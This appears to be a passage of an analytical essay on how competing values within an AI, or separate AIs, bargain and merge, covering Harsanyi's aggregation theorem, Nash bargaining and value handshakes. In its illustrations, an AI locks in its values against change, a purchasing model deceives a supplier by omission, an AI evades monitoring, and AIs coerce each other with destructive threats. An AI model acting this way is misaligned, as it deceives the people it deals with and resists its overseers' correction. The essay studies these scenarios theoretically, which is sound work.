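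A habit that activates often can still be weak. In *Value Formation*, a theoretical model of how learned habits turn into values, each habit has an activation strength that determines what happens when several compete. A habit whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength ranges from 30 to 500. The order of events also matters, even when strengths are equal. Suppose a person likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and panics when one is near. If they live somewhere with few spiders, the first two tendencies may combine into "I like spiders" before the fear has much effect. When they later move to a country full of spiders, they may settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If all three tendencies had been active from the start, the person might have developed only a mild interest, kept in check by the fear.

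A value can also benefit from arriving early. Ngo suggests in *Coalitional agency* that even unintelligent subagents might keep substantial influence over much smarter ones if they secure it first, just as his own childhood goals still affect what he does. In Turner's story, the diamond shard already gets the available reward, so there is less pressure for newer concepts to replace it. Later, the AI locks this value in by foreseeing which plans would weaken it and rejecting them. Ngo's version relies on later selves honoring earlier commitments, so it is only as secure as his argument from symmetry.

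A habit's most important advantage may be a connection to planning. According to *Value Formation*, some habits act on the process that works out what the agent values. They might block certain lines of thought, or stop the process early and accept some inconsistency. These habits get more weight in the final values than habits that can't affect the process. For example, a person may refuse to consider any argument for hating their friends. That refusal competes with other values in the result, and it also protects the friendship from the reasoning.

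One forum commenter goes much further, arguing that reflection in a mind made of shards produces a utility function that mostly extends the one or few shards most closely involved in reflective thought, rather than a fair sum of all of them. Motives such as doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because they are part of the machinery that first does the reflecting. The commenter compares other shards to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it. Few people conclude from this urge that eating ice cream is a basic moral good, and a reflective mind might likewise plan around such an urge without endorsing it. Many of an AI's safety-related values might be urges of this kind, separate from the machinery that does its planning.

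If so, good behavior in training would be poor evidence of what an AI would value after reflection. The purchasing model's honesty might determine how it answers direct questions, yet play no part in its choice of long-term plans. This is a conjecture, and the commenter wants a theory of which shards survive, but it exposes a weak point in Turner's story. In a discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic argued that many of the AI's shards would concern thinking rather than diamonds, and saw no reason why reflection should end in maximizing diamonds. The reply pointed to the steps in Turner's story where the AI guards against changes to its values and performs the handshake. Those steps favor diamonds only if the diamond shard already has a large role in planning. Turner assumes that it does, because training has used it in so many situations. He also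 says that he isn't trying to produce a pure diamond maximizer, and his AI keeps weaker motives for games and approval.

Values that are easy to compute may have an advantage too. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a set of parts with different motives, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the parts' wishes into actions. If the parts have limited computing power, those with simple values can use more of it to understand the world. Giving every part more time to think may not preserve the balance between them, because nobody knows how each would change. The post is about people an AI is trying to serve, but the same concern applies to an AI's own values. An AI can easily score "acquire servers", but to score "be honest" it may have to judge what the supplier will infer from silence.

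A value that affects what the model tries or thinks about also affects which tendencies training strengthens next, so it could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Turner imagines that if power-seeking kept growing, other shards would try to stop it, because each update would reduce their share of control. Here too, a small shard would have to rely on the whole model's foresight.

Human oversight can shift the balance the other way. Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with people might gain influence because it could easily warn them about the others, even if it never did. Monitoring that an AI could evade might therefore still improve its behavior. For this to work, the aligned subagent needs enough control over the model's output to deliver the warning, people have to take the warning seriously, and the other subagents have to expect both. The aligned subagent has more bargaining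 power when people are better at recognising and acting on such warnings.

### What happens if the values don't agree?

If bargaining failed, a subagent could fall back on warning humans. In most cases, though, it is unclear what failure would mean for values that share one mind. Two agents can stop negotiating and write to the supplier separately, but a model's values have to act through the same model.

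Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, faced this problem when they treated a person's uncertainty between moral theories as bargaining among those theories. They stress that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They therefore look for a disagreement point that makes the method's recommendations sensible, and suggest three kinds. The first gives each theory its worst available outcome, counting either all the options or only those on the Pareto frontier. The second is a "random dictator", a lottery that picks one theory to decide, with probability equal to the person's confidence in it. The third is set from outside the bargain, such as the outcome of doing nothing.

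These suggestions give very different starting points when applied to the supplier's earlier figures. The options were no sale, full disclosure with a few servers, and one omitted fact with many servers.

| Disagreement point | Resources | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, so no sale | 0 | 0 |
| Each value's worst outcome of all | 0 | 0 |
| Each value's worst outcome on the frontier | 1 | 1 |
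| Random dictator with equal odds | 2 | 1.5 |

If the fallback is no sale, both values gain from full disclosure, from the omission, and from any lottery between them. If the fallback is a random dictator, it amounts to a fair coin toss between full disclosure, which honesty would choose, and the omission, which resources would choose. Bargaining cannot improve on that toss for one value without making the other worse off.

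To use a random dictator, we also need the probability that each subagent is chosen. For a person unsure which moral theory is right, these probabilities can be their confidence in each theory. But a model can have both honesty and resource-seeking among its motives without being uncertain about anything. If we instead set the probabilities by how strongly each motive influences the model, we assume the distribution of power that the bargain was supposed to explain.

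*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes another approach, in which each moral theory gets a representative and a share of the person's resources in proportion to their confidence in it. In one example, a donor is equally torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes all births. If each representative spends half of the money alone, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather fund malaria bed nets than waste the money, so both can gain from a deal. Because each representative has a budget, it is clear what happens if they don't reach one. The values inside a model, such as honesty, have no such budgets, although a designer could perhaps build a system that assigned them.

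For a trained model, the most natural fallback may be its current behavior, in which each value wins wherever it is stronger. Turner's handshake implicitly uses this fallback. But the fallback changes with the situation. When the supplier asks a direct question, the purchasing model's honesty may be strong enough to make it disclose everything. When the model fills in an order form with no questions on it, honesty may have no influence, so the same two values would bargain from very different positions.

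## Why the compromise takes the form of a weighted sum

Whatever position the parties bargain from, writers on AI mergers usually expect them to settle on a weighted sum of their utilities. This expectation comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that, under a few modest conditions, a person's judgments about the good of a whole society must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The same theorem covers mergers if the parties take the place of society's members and the agent they build takes the place of the person judging.

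### The theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state it with these premises:

- Each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They rank every pair of lotteries, are transitive, don't flip when probabilities change by a tiny amount (continuity), and satisfy an axiom called independence, discussed below.
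- The merged agent's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy these axioms too.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent.

Take any utility functions u₁ to uₙ that represent the parties' preferences, and any U that represents the merged agent's. Then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b has no effect on choices. The weights could still be zero or negative, and Harsanyi noted that he needed a further postulate to rule out negative ones. We can make them all positive by also requiring that the merged agent prefer one lottery to another whenever some party does and no party prefers the reverse. If two parties want exactly the same thing, only their combined weight matters.

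The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* starts from the premise that if every party prefers A to B, so does the merged agent, which is harder to reject than Harsanyi's premise about indifference. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected more.) Harsanyi's premise follows if there are two options, C and D, where every party prefers C. Suppose every party is indifferent between A and B, but the merged agent prefers B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, every party prefers the mixture with A, so the merged agent must too, however small the chance is. But if the merged agent preferred B to A, then by continuity it would still prefer the mixture with B once the chance was small enough, which is a contradiction.

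### A proof with four outcomes

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) says that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake and that later writers published various other proofs. The paper's own proof is easy to follow using the negotiation over servers. The resource agent and the honesty agent get 0 and 0 from no sale (X), 1 and 2 from full disclosure (Y), and 3 and 1 from leaving out one awkward fact (Z). In a fourth outcome (W), which gives them 4 and 3, full disclosure impresses the supplier so much that it sells even more servers at a discount.

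Suppose the merged agent's utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 3 and 4. Giving each party's utility a weight of 1 reproduces these numbers. This proves little, because two weights and a constant can match any three numbers for X, Y and Z. To prove the theorem, we must show that the same weights also give the right number for W.

A fair coin toss between W and X gives the resource agent an expected utility of 2 and the honesty agent 1.5, and so does a fair coin toss between Y and Z. Both agents are indifferent between the two tosses, so the merged agent must be too. Its utilities for W and X must therefore add up to the same total as its utilities for Y and Z, which makes its utility for W 7. The weighted sum for W is also 7 (4 + 3).

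With more parties and outcomes, the proof starts with a set of outcomes for which some weighted sum of the parties' utilities is sure to match the merged agent's utilities. For each outcome outside the set, it constructs two lotteries that every party is indifferent between, only one of which includes that outcome. The merged agent must be indifferent too, so its utility for that outcome must equal the same weighted sum.

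To see why the weights must be positive, suppose the merged agent valued Y at 1 and Z at 4 instead. The weights would then be 1.4 for resources and −0.2 for honesty. This agent would prefer a one-in-three chance of Z, with no sale otherwise, to getting Y for certain. The resource agent's expected utility is 1 either way, but the honesty agent's falls from 2 to a third. Because the gamble hurts one party and helps neither, the stronger unanimity condition excludes such an agent.

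### Rules that choose what nobody wants

A rule that changes people's weights from option to option, instead of keeping them fixed, can pick an option that everyone likes less, even if the changes are meant to be fair. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gave an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Because breast cancer mostly affects women and prostate cancer affects men, the rule counts Alice's opinion double on breast cancer and Bob's double on prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the rule picks the prostate cancer cure, although both of them prefer the other one.

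The reversal happens because the weights depend on which option is being considered. A mind made of shards might have the same problem, since each shard's influence depends on the situation. It could then choose plans that are worse by every one of its values.

A concern for equality can also lead the merged agent to choose an outcome that every party likes less than an available alternative. Suppose the agent scores each outcome by the utility of whichever party does worse. Y and Z each score 1, and so does a coin toss between them. A smaller sale that gives each party 1.2 scores 1.2, so the agent chooses it. But both parties would prefer the toss, which gives them expected utilities of 2 and 1.5. According to the forum post, this is a reason to leave any extra term for equality out of an AI's goals.

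The agent could instead choose the lottery that maximises the lower of the two parties' expected utilities. If both parties prefer one lottery to another, an agent following this rule does too. But the rule ranks the coin toss between Y and Z above both of them, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

### The argument from the Pareto frontier

A geometric argument also leads to weighted sums, and a forum commenter has used it to describe how AIs could merge. If we leave out W again, we can plot every lottery over X, Y and Z as a point, with the resource agent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the honesty agent's on the vertical. The three outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the lotteries fill it. Because the parties can always randomise, this set of points is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

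Parties who can build whatever agent they like will aim for a point on the Pareto frontier. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, we can draw a straight line through any point on the frontier that leaves the whole set on one side. All points on the line have the same weighted sum of utilities, with weights set by the line's slope, and no point in the set has a higher sum. So every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum.

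In the example, the frontier is the side of the triangle from Y to Z. The line along it corresponds to a weight of 1 on resources and 2 on honesty. With these weights, Y, Z and every lottery between them score 5. Positive weights in any other ratio select either Y or Z with certainty. No weights single out the fair coin toss between Y and Z, even if that is what the parties want.

A lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't be higher than the utility of the best outcome. If Y and Z are equally good, an agent that maximises the sum is indifferent between the toss and either outcome. If one is better, the agent prefers that one to the toss.

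The commenter proposes tossing the coin before building the agent. The parties bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build an agent that maximises the resulting sum. For example, they might give a 50% chance to equal weights, which lead to Z, and a 50% chance to a weight of 3 on honesty, which leads to Y. The parties' expected utilities before the draw are then 2 and 1.5, as they wanted, and the agent they build is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

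The same method works for Dai's paperclip and staple AIs. In a version of the case from the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, each AI has a 30% chance of winning a war for the universe. Neither will accept a merger that gives it less than a 30% chance of reaching its goal, so both reject any agent that is sure to pursue the other's goal. A fair coin toss between the two goals gives each of them 50%. The participant who raised the case agreed that this works, but found it unsatisfying because the parties choose the lottery themselves and the agent they build afterwards doesn't embody their shared preference. That is true, and it means that no utility function can represent what the two AIs jointly wanted, but it doesn't change the prediction that the AI they end up with will maximise one.

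Many mergers wouldn't need a coin toss. Suppose two agents share a cake, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. The frontier is then curved, and each point on it is the only maximum for some weights. Equal weights give each agent half the cake and a utility of about 0.71, more than the 0.5 it would expect from tossing a coin for the whole cake. An agent with twice the other's weight gets four-fifths. A coin toss matters when utility rises in direct proportion to cake, because any unequal weights then give one agent everything. Even then, the agents may not need one if they don't yet know whose cake will take fewer resources to make. A merged agent that weights them equally will bake for whichever one that turns out to be, so each has an even chance of getting all of a larger total.

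The geometry does not explain how the parties choose their point. They might use a formula that doesn't involve sums, such as the Nash bargaining solution, and still choose a point that maximises a weighted sum. In that case, the weights describe the result, but the parties didn't use them to find it.

### The independence axiom and fairness

The independence axiom requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a judge of social welfare shouldn't have to obey it. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it outright to either of them.

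Peitler and Schlag show how this preference contradicts the axiom. Let A be a universe of paperclips and B a universe of staples, and suppose the merged agent prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one. Getting A for certain is the same as a toss between A and A. Both tosses give a half chance of A, so by independence the agent must prefer B to A. The same reasoning applied to B shows that it must prefer A to B, which is a contradiction. Peitler and Schlag conclude that no ranking that satisfies the axioms can always agree with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the even split when the parties' positions are symmetrical.

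An agent that gives up the axiom needs some way to commit to the result of a coin toss. Suppose the coin comes up paperclips. The agent could now make paperclips or toss again, and if it always prefers a toss to a certain result, it will keep tossing and never make anything. To stop, it has to remember that the staple AI already had its chance and treat the first toss as final. Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to stand by earlier agreements of this kind.

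The parties could also care about fairness themselves. If the staple AI dislikes losing without a toss more than losing after one, these are different outcomes with different utilities, and the theorem still applies. The conflict arises only when the merged agent values fairness for its own sake and no party does. Diamond's objection is therefore stronger for human societies than for AIs that want only paperclips or staples. Those AIs want the toss because they would refuse the deal without it, and tossing before the merger gives them what they want if the loser accepts the result.

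A single coin toss is less attractive when the parties can't foresee the choices ahead. It may give one party priority indefinitely, when they would rather settle each new conflict fairly as it comes up. A weighted sum can't reflect that preference unless some party's utility function already includes it.

### How well the other premises fit AIs

Separate agents have a good reason to insist on unanimity, since none of them would knowingly help build an AI that passes over an option they all prefer. Nothing enforces unanimity inside a trained model, so training can produce a model that does things none of its values favor, like the mind in Turner's example that loses both dogs and diamonds by daydreaming about dogs. For a single model, the theorem describes what the model might reach through reflection rather than what training produces.

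Even among separate parties, unanimity is more questionable when the outcome is uncertain, because everyone may favor a gamble that is sure to leave one of them with nothing, as in the toss for the universe. Fleurbaey and Mongin count doubts about unanimity under risk among the weighty objections to the theorem, along with Diamond's.

The parties must also agree about the probabilities. According to *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the compromise is a fixed weighted sum when they have a common prior, but a more general result is needed when their beliefs differ.

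Finally, the list of parties and their preferences has to stay fixed. The forum post added this condition after a commenter pointed out that otherwise people could gain by creating, destroying or modifying other people. AIs could do this more easily than people can. For example, if every agent gets a weight of 1, the resource agent can double its influence by copying itself before the merger.

### Parties with more than one utility function

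Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each party can rank every pair of lotteries, but many learned values are too vague for that. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, January 2026) gives each party a set of utility functions. A party considers one lottery at least as good as another only if all its functions agree, and otherwise it may reserve judgment.

For example, the honesty agent may be unsure whether leaving out a fact is a lie. If it is, the omission, Z, is worth 1. If it isn't, Z is worth 3, because a bigger sale leads to more honest dealings later. Full disclosure, Y, is worth 2 either way, so the honesty agent can't rank Y against Z. The resource agent prefers Z.

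Earlier work had extended the usual unanimity principle to such parties. The extended principle requires each of the merged agent's utility functions to be a weighted sum of some combination of the parties' functions, but it lets the merged agent ignore the other combinations. In the example, the merged agent could use only the strict view of honesty, with a weight of 3. Y would then score 7 and Z 6, so the merged agent would choose Y, although neither party considers Y at least as good as Z.

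Kurata and Nakamura add a principle that forbids this: if no party considers one lottery at least as good as another, the merged agent must not either. They prove that for every combination of the parties' utility functions, the merged agent must then have a function that is a weighted sum of them. The proof assumes that all the functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, such as Y above X. If the merged agent keeps a weight of 3 on honesty under both views, Y still scores 7, but Z scores 6 on the strict view and 12 on the lenient one, so the agent now leaves Y and Z unranked. It could have a single utility function instead, but that function would have to rank Z above Y.

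So a merger doesn't necessarily remove indecision. If all the parties have the same set of utility functions and the merged agent respects both principles, the merged agent must have that set too. To get a single function, the parties would have to resolve their own uncertainty first or give up the new principle.

### Does the sum measure anything?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's welfare, but the economist Amartya Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem". Its utilities summarise choices between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives go.

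Even the addition depends on how we write the preferences down. The resource agent's numbers, 0, 1 and 3, rank the three outcomes in the same order as their squares, 0, 1 and 9. If we describe its preferences with the squares, we have to take their square roots before adding, so the merged function is no longer a weighted sum of the parties' numbers. John Weymark, who surveyed the debate, concluded that the weighted-sum form has no significance of its own because the choice to use expected-utility numbers is arbitrary.

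Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare. They assume the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the theorem's premises. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the welfare numbers must then also be expected-utility numbers. Anyone else who satisfies the premises therefore maximises a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still differ from person to person, which they admit is a weakness because utilitarians count everyone equally.

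AIs can merge without any concept of welfare, so Sen's objection doesn't undermine the prediction that they will use a weighted sum. The objection does mean that using a weighted sum is no evidence that the compromise is fair or good, since an agent that gives honesty a weight of 0.001 satisfies every premise.

The theorem holds whatever scales the parties use, so the weights mean nothing until someone fixes the scales. Harsanyi (2008) accepted in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we can't add different people's utilities unless they are in the same units. He thought people could estimate how these utilities compare, with some errors, because the same psychological laws determine how each person's character and circumstances affect their satisfaction. He expected larger errors across cultures. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser may have no common psychology on which to base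 such estimates.

Sen also wanted weights that don't depend on the particular utility functions in the sum. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version of the theorem for a rule that must handle every possible set of utility functions. If the rule ranks two options using only the utilities that the parties assign to those two, the same weights apply to every set. But Mongin's rule takes the utility numbers as input, so they must already be on comparable scales.

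### Weights that depend on the context

Peitler and Schlag looked for a rule that uses only preferences, satisfies the expected utility axioms, respects unanimity and treats all parties alike. They also considered two limits on the information the rule could use. The first was to ignore preferences about unavailable options, and the second was to keep the ranking of the remaining options unchanged when some drop out. They proved that no rule meets all these demands, but that slightly relaxing either limit leaves exactly one rule.

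Both resulting rules scale each party's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add the utilities with equal weights. The first rule takes the best and worst from the available options, and the second takes them from all outcomes possible in that setting. With two parties, the proofs require at least eight possible outcomes, but an example with fewer is enough to show how the rules work.

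| Outcomes used to set the scale | Score for Y | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Y and Z only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X, Y, Z and an unavailable outcome worth 10 to the resource agent and 0 to the honesty agent | 1.10 | 0.80 |

In each row, the agent maximises a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but the weights differ from row to row. An agent that rescales whenever its options change therefore has no single utility function for all its choices. The parties could fix the scale by agreeing once on what counts as possible, but that agreement would also fix the weights.

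Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. For bargaining, they recommend using the available options as the context, because a fair share of the gains shouldn't depend on outcomes the parties would never accept. They also exclude any option that leaves a party worse off than it would be without a deal.

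## How bargaining power sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a merged agent maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, but it does not determine the weights. Parties that can refuse to merge will settle the weights by bargaining, and what each party can get depends largely on how well it would do without a deal.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The usual prediction of where two bargainers end up comes from the mathematician John Nash. As Kalai and Kalai (2011) set it out, two parties face a convex set of achievable utility pairs and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂). Nash's solution is the pair that leaves neither party below the disagreement point and maximises the product of their gains:

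(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

In the negotiation over servers, no sale gives the resource agent and the honesty agent 0 each, full disclosure gives them 1 and 2, and leaving out one awkward fact gives them 3 and 1. If they agree to a lottery with probability t of the omission and 1 − t of full disclosure, their expected utilities are 1 + 2t and 2 − t. The product of these is largest at t = ¾, where the agents expect 2.5 and 1.25. If the resource agent could get 1.5 by buying some servers alone, its gain from the lottery would fall to 2t − 0.5, and the product of the two agents' gains would be largest at t = 1, where the omission is certain. The resource agent never uses its outside option, but having it raises its utility from 2.5 to 3.

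Nash's product also stops a party from gaining by inflating its utilities, which *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out is possible with the plain sum. If the honesty agent multiplies all its utilities by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times larger, so the same lottery still comes first.

When the parties have unequal power, each gain gets an exponent, and the parties maximise

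(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂, with p₁ + p₂ = 1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's confidence in each moral theory as the exponents. When separate agents bargain, the exponents can reflect how patient each one is. In a standard model, two players take turns making offers and value a deal less the longer it takes. As the time between offers shrinks, the result approaches the outcome this formula gives. A player that discounts delay half as fast as the other has an exponent of two-thirds.

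Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that splitting a party into two identical copies changes nothing if the copies divide its exponent between them, because x^α × x^β = x^(α+β). An agent therefore gains nothing by copying itself before the merger, unless the others give each copy a full share of power.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed instead that each party get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The resource agent could gain at most 3 and the honesty agent at most 2, so they settle on a 57% chance of the omission, which gives each about 71% of its maximum. Suppose a regulation then bans any deal worth more than 1.25 to the honesty agent. Nash's choice is still allowed, so his rule still selects it, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives the honesty agent only 1.14 because its largest possible gain has fallen. *Weak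 independence of irrelevant alternatives* criticizes Nash's rule for keeping the choice fixed even when losing options has changed the parties' bargaining power. Nash's rule can also leave a party worse off after its opportunities improve. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that, among rules meeting the usual conditions, only Nash's always keeps its choice when other options disappear, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's never hurts a party whose opportunities have improved.

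### From the deal to the weights

Once the parties have chosen a point on the frontier, we can work out which weighted sum it maximises. Let g₁ and g₂ be the parties' gains at the Nash point. Raising the first gain by a tiny amount ε increases the product by a fraction p₁ε/g₁, and lowering the second by δ reduces it by a fraction p₂δ/g₂. No small shift along the frontier can improve the product, so the increase never outweighs the reduction. The same test applies to a weighted sum, where the shift adds a₁ε and subtracts a₂δ. The tests match if

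a₁ = p₁/g₁ and a₂ = p₂/g₂.

Each party's weight is therefore proportional to its power divided by its gain. Because the achievable set is convex, a point has the highest weighted sum overall if no small shift from it raises that sum.

In the server example, power is equal and the gains are 2.5 and 1.25, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, as the slope of the frontier requires. The agent with the larger gain gets the smaller weight because weights also convert between the agents' units. If the honesty agent multiplies its utilities by a thousand, its gain grows a thousandfold and its weight shrinks to match. Weight multiplied by gain stays fixed, so a party's power is its share of the total weighted gain.

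Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case where the weights match the bargaining powers. Each of two theories assigns 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's, and both assign 0.7 to a third option. With the disagreement point at zero, Nash's solution is the third option whenever each theory's power is between 0.3 and 0.7, so one theory's power can more than double without changing the decision. Each weight is a theory's power divided by its gain, and both theories gain 0.7, so the weights have the same ratio as the powers.

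### The value handshake

The best-known proposal for setting weights between AIs bases them on each AI's chance of winning a war. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meeting an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. Fighting would divert resources into weapons, leave even the winner weak against third parties, and perhaps provoke the loser into destroying everything. Both AIs can also predict the result. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can replace themselves with one AI that aims for paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander thinks this is better than dividing the universe between them, because the new AI can use each resource for whichever goal it suits best and present a united front to outsiders.

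Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, also expects each side's probability of victory to determine its share. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division to a war. Tomasik adds that a faction should count its prospects for growth, so a small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle too early. He doesn't present the result as fair, because those with more power get more of what they want.

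Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.7 and the thumbtack AI with probability 0.3. The war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each AI's utility equals the share of the original resources it gets. Without a deal, their expected utilities are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A deal saves the 0.20 that the war would destroy. With equal exponents, Nash's solution splits that saving evenly, so the AIs get 0.66 and 0.34.

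The stronger AI's advantage depends on how destructive the war would be.

| Share of resources destroyed by war | Paperclip AI | Thumbtack AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One-fifth | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a war would destroy everything, an AI gains nothing from being likely to win it. The stronger AI would get exactly 70% in every row only if the exponents were also 0.7 and 0.3, which would give it 70% of whatever peace saves. That would count its strength twice, in the disagreement point and in the division of the savings. It might have some other advantage in the talks, such as patience, but a larger army doesn't by itself provide one.

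### Dividing by strength and weighting by strength

The gains in the main example are 0.10 each, so the implied weights are equal, even though one AI gets almost twice as much as the other. Each unit of resources adds the same amount to the merged function whichever AI's goal it serves, so the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions. To secure the 0.66 to 0.34 division, the AIs have to write it into the deal separately, or draw lots before merging, with a 66% chance that the merged agent makes only paperclips.

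Now suppose the two AIs use their chances of victory as utility weights. A unit of resources adds 0.7 to the weighted sum if it becomes paperclips and 0.3 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the merged agent makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets nothing, less than the 0.24 it expects from war, so it refuses to merge. "In proportion to their strength" can therefore mean either dividing the resources by strength or weighting the utilities by it. Alexander's 60-40 mix reads most naturally as a division of resources, but a programmer who used 0.6 and 0.4 as utility weights would build an agent that makes only paperclips.

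The parties could try to avoid this with a function that strictly prefers a mix, such as 0.6 ln(paperclips) + 0.4 ln(thumbtacks), which would choose a 60-40 division without a lottery. But this function is not a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and an agent maximising it would turn down gambles that both parties want. For example, if a gamble has even odds of shrinking total resources by half or growing them by 90%, both AIs expect to gain 20%. The merged agent refuses it because the logarithm falls more with the loss than it rises with the gain.

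The gap between dividing resources and weighting utilities narrows if the AIs value extra resources less as they get more. Let each AI's utility be the square root of its share, set the disagreement point at zero, and give the AIs exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. Nash's solution again divides the resources 70 to 30. The utilities are √0.7 ≈ 0.84 and √0.3 ≈ 0.55, so the weights are in the ratio 0.7/0.84 to 0.3/0.55, or about 0.60 to 0.40 when scaled to sum to 1. Because the frontier is curved, an agent with these weights will choose the 70-30 division by itself.

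| Utility of a share x | Strengths 0.7 and 0.3 used as | Division | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Exponents | 70 to 30 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| x | Weights | 100 to 0 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| √x | Exponents | 70 to 30 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| √x | Weights | 84 to 16 | 0.70 and 0.30 |

Using the AIs' strengths as weights favors the stronger AI in both cases, and how much the weaker one loses depends on the shape of the utility functions.

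Tomasik mentions agents that value each additional unit of matter more than the last. If an agent's utility is the square of the amount it gets, half of the matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so the agent would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything. He concludes that such agents may prefer not to compromise, but two of them could still agree to a lottery. If war would destroy a fifth of the matter, a 50% chance of winning the war is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to each agent, while a 50% chance of winning the lottery is worth 0.5.

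The same confusion can arise within one mind. In *Respecting your local preferences*, two-thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. The larger part reasons that, because it is larger, all the agent's time should go to saving the world. This arrangement doesn't last, and the parts end up using Nash bargaining.

Suppose the agent may be in any of five equally likely situations, in which an hour of world-saving work is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, while an hour of games is always worth 1. The part that wants to save the world has an exponent of two-thirds, the part that wants to play games has one-third, and the disagreement point is zero. The best plan is then to play in the two situations where work achieves least and work in the other three. This gives the world-saving part 12 of a possible 15 and the games part 2 of a possible 5. The implied weight on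 games is three times the weight on world-saving, because the games part's gains are much smaller. For a trained model, the exponents would have to come from each value's influence over behavior and training, which is much harder to measure than a share of an army.

### Threats

Nash's solution also rewards a party for making the other's fallback worse. When two parties with equal exponents divide a fixed stock of resources that both value linearly, the first party's share is

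½ + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

as long as it lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the other party's fallback by some amount therefore earns half that amount.

Suppose the paperclip AI builds a device that would ruin everything the thumbtack AI could win in a war. At the disagreement point, the thumbtack AI's payoff falls from 0.24 to 0, while the paperclip AI's stays at 0.56. The paperclip AI's share of the peace deal rises from 0.66 to 0.78, and the thumbtack AI's falls from 0.34 to 0.22, which is less than it would have expected from war before the device existed. The thumbtack AI's best reply is to build a similar device, which moves the disagreement point to zero for both and the division to half each. The devices determine the division even if neither AI uses them. A threat that would hurt its maker still increases the maker's share if it would hurt the other party more.

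When the frontier is curved, a threat changes the weights too. For example, suppose two equally powerful agents each value a share of a cake at its square root, and will toss a coin for the whole cake if they can't agree. The disagreement point is a utility of 0.5 each, and they split the cake in half with equal weights. If one agent can ruin the cake whenever the other wins the toss, the other's fallback drops to zero. The agent making the threat now gets 71% of the cake, and its implied weight rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Someone who saw only the merged function couldn't tell whether the extra weight came from patience, a good outside option or a threat.

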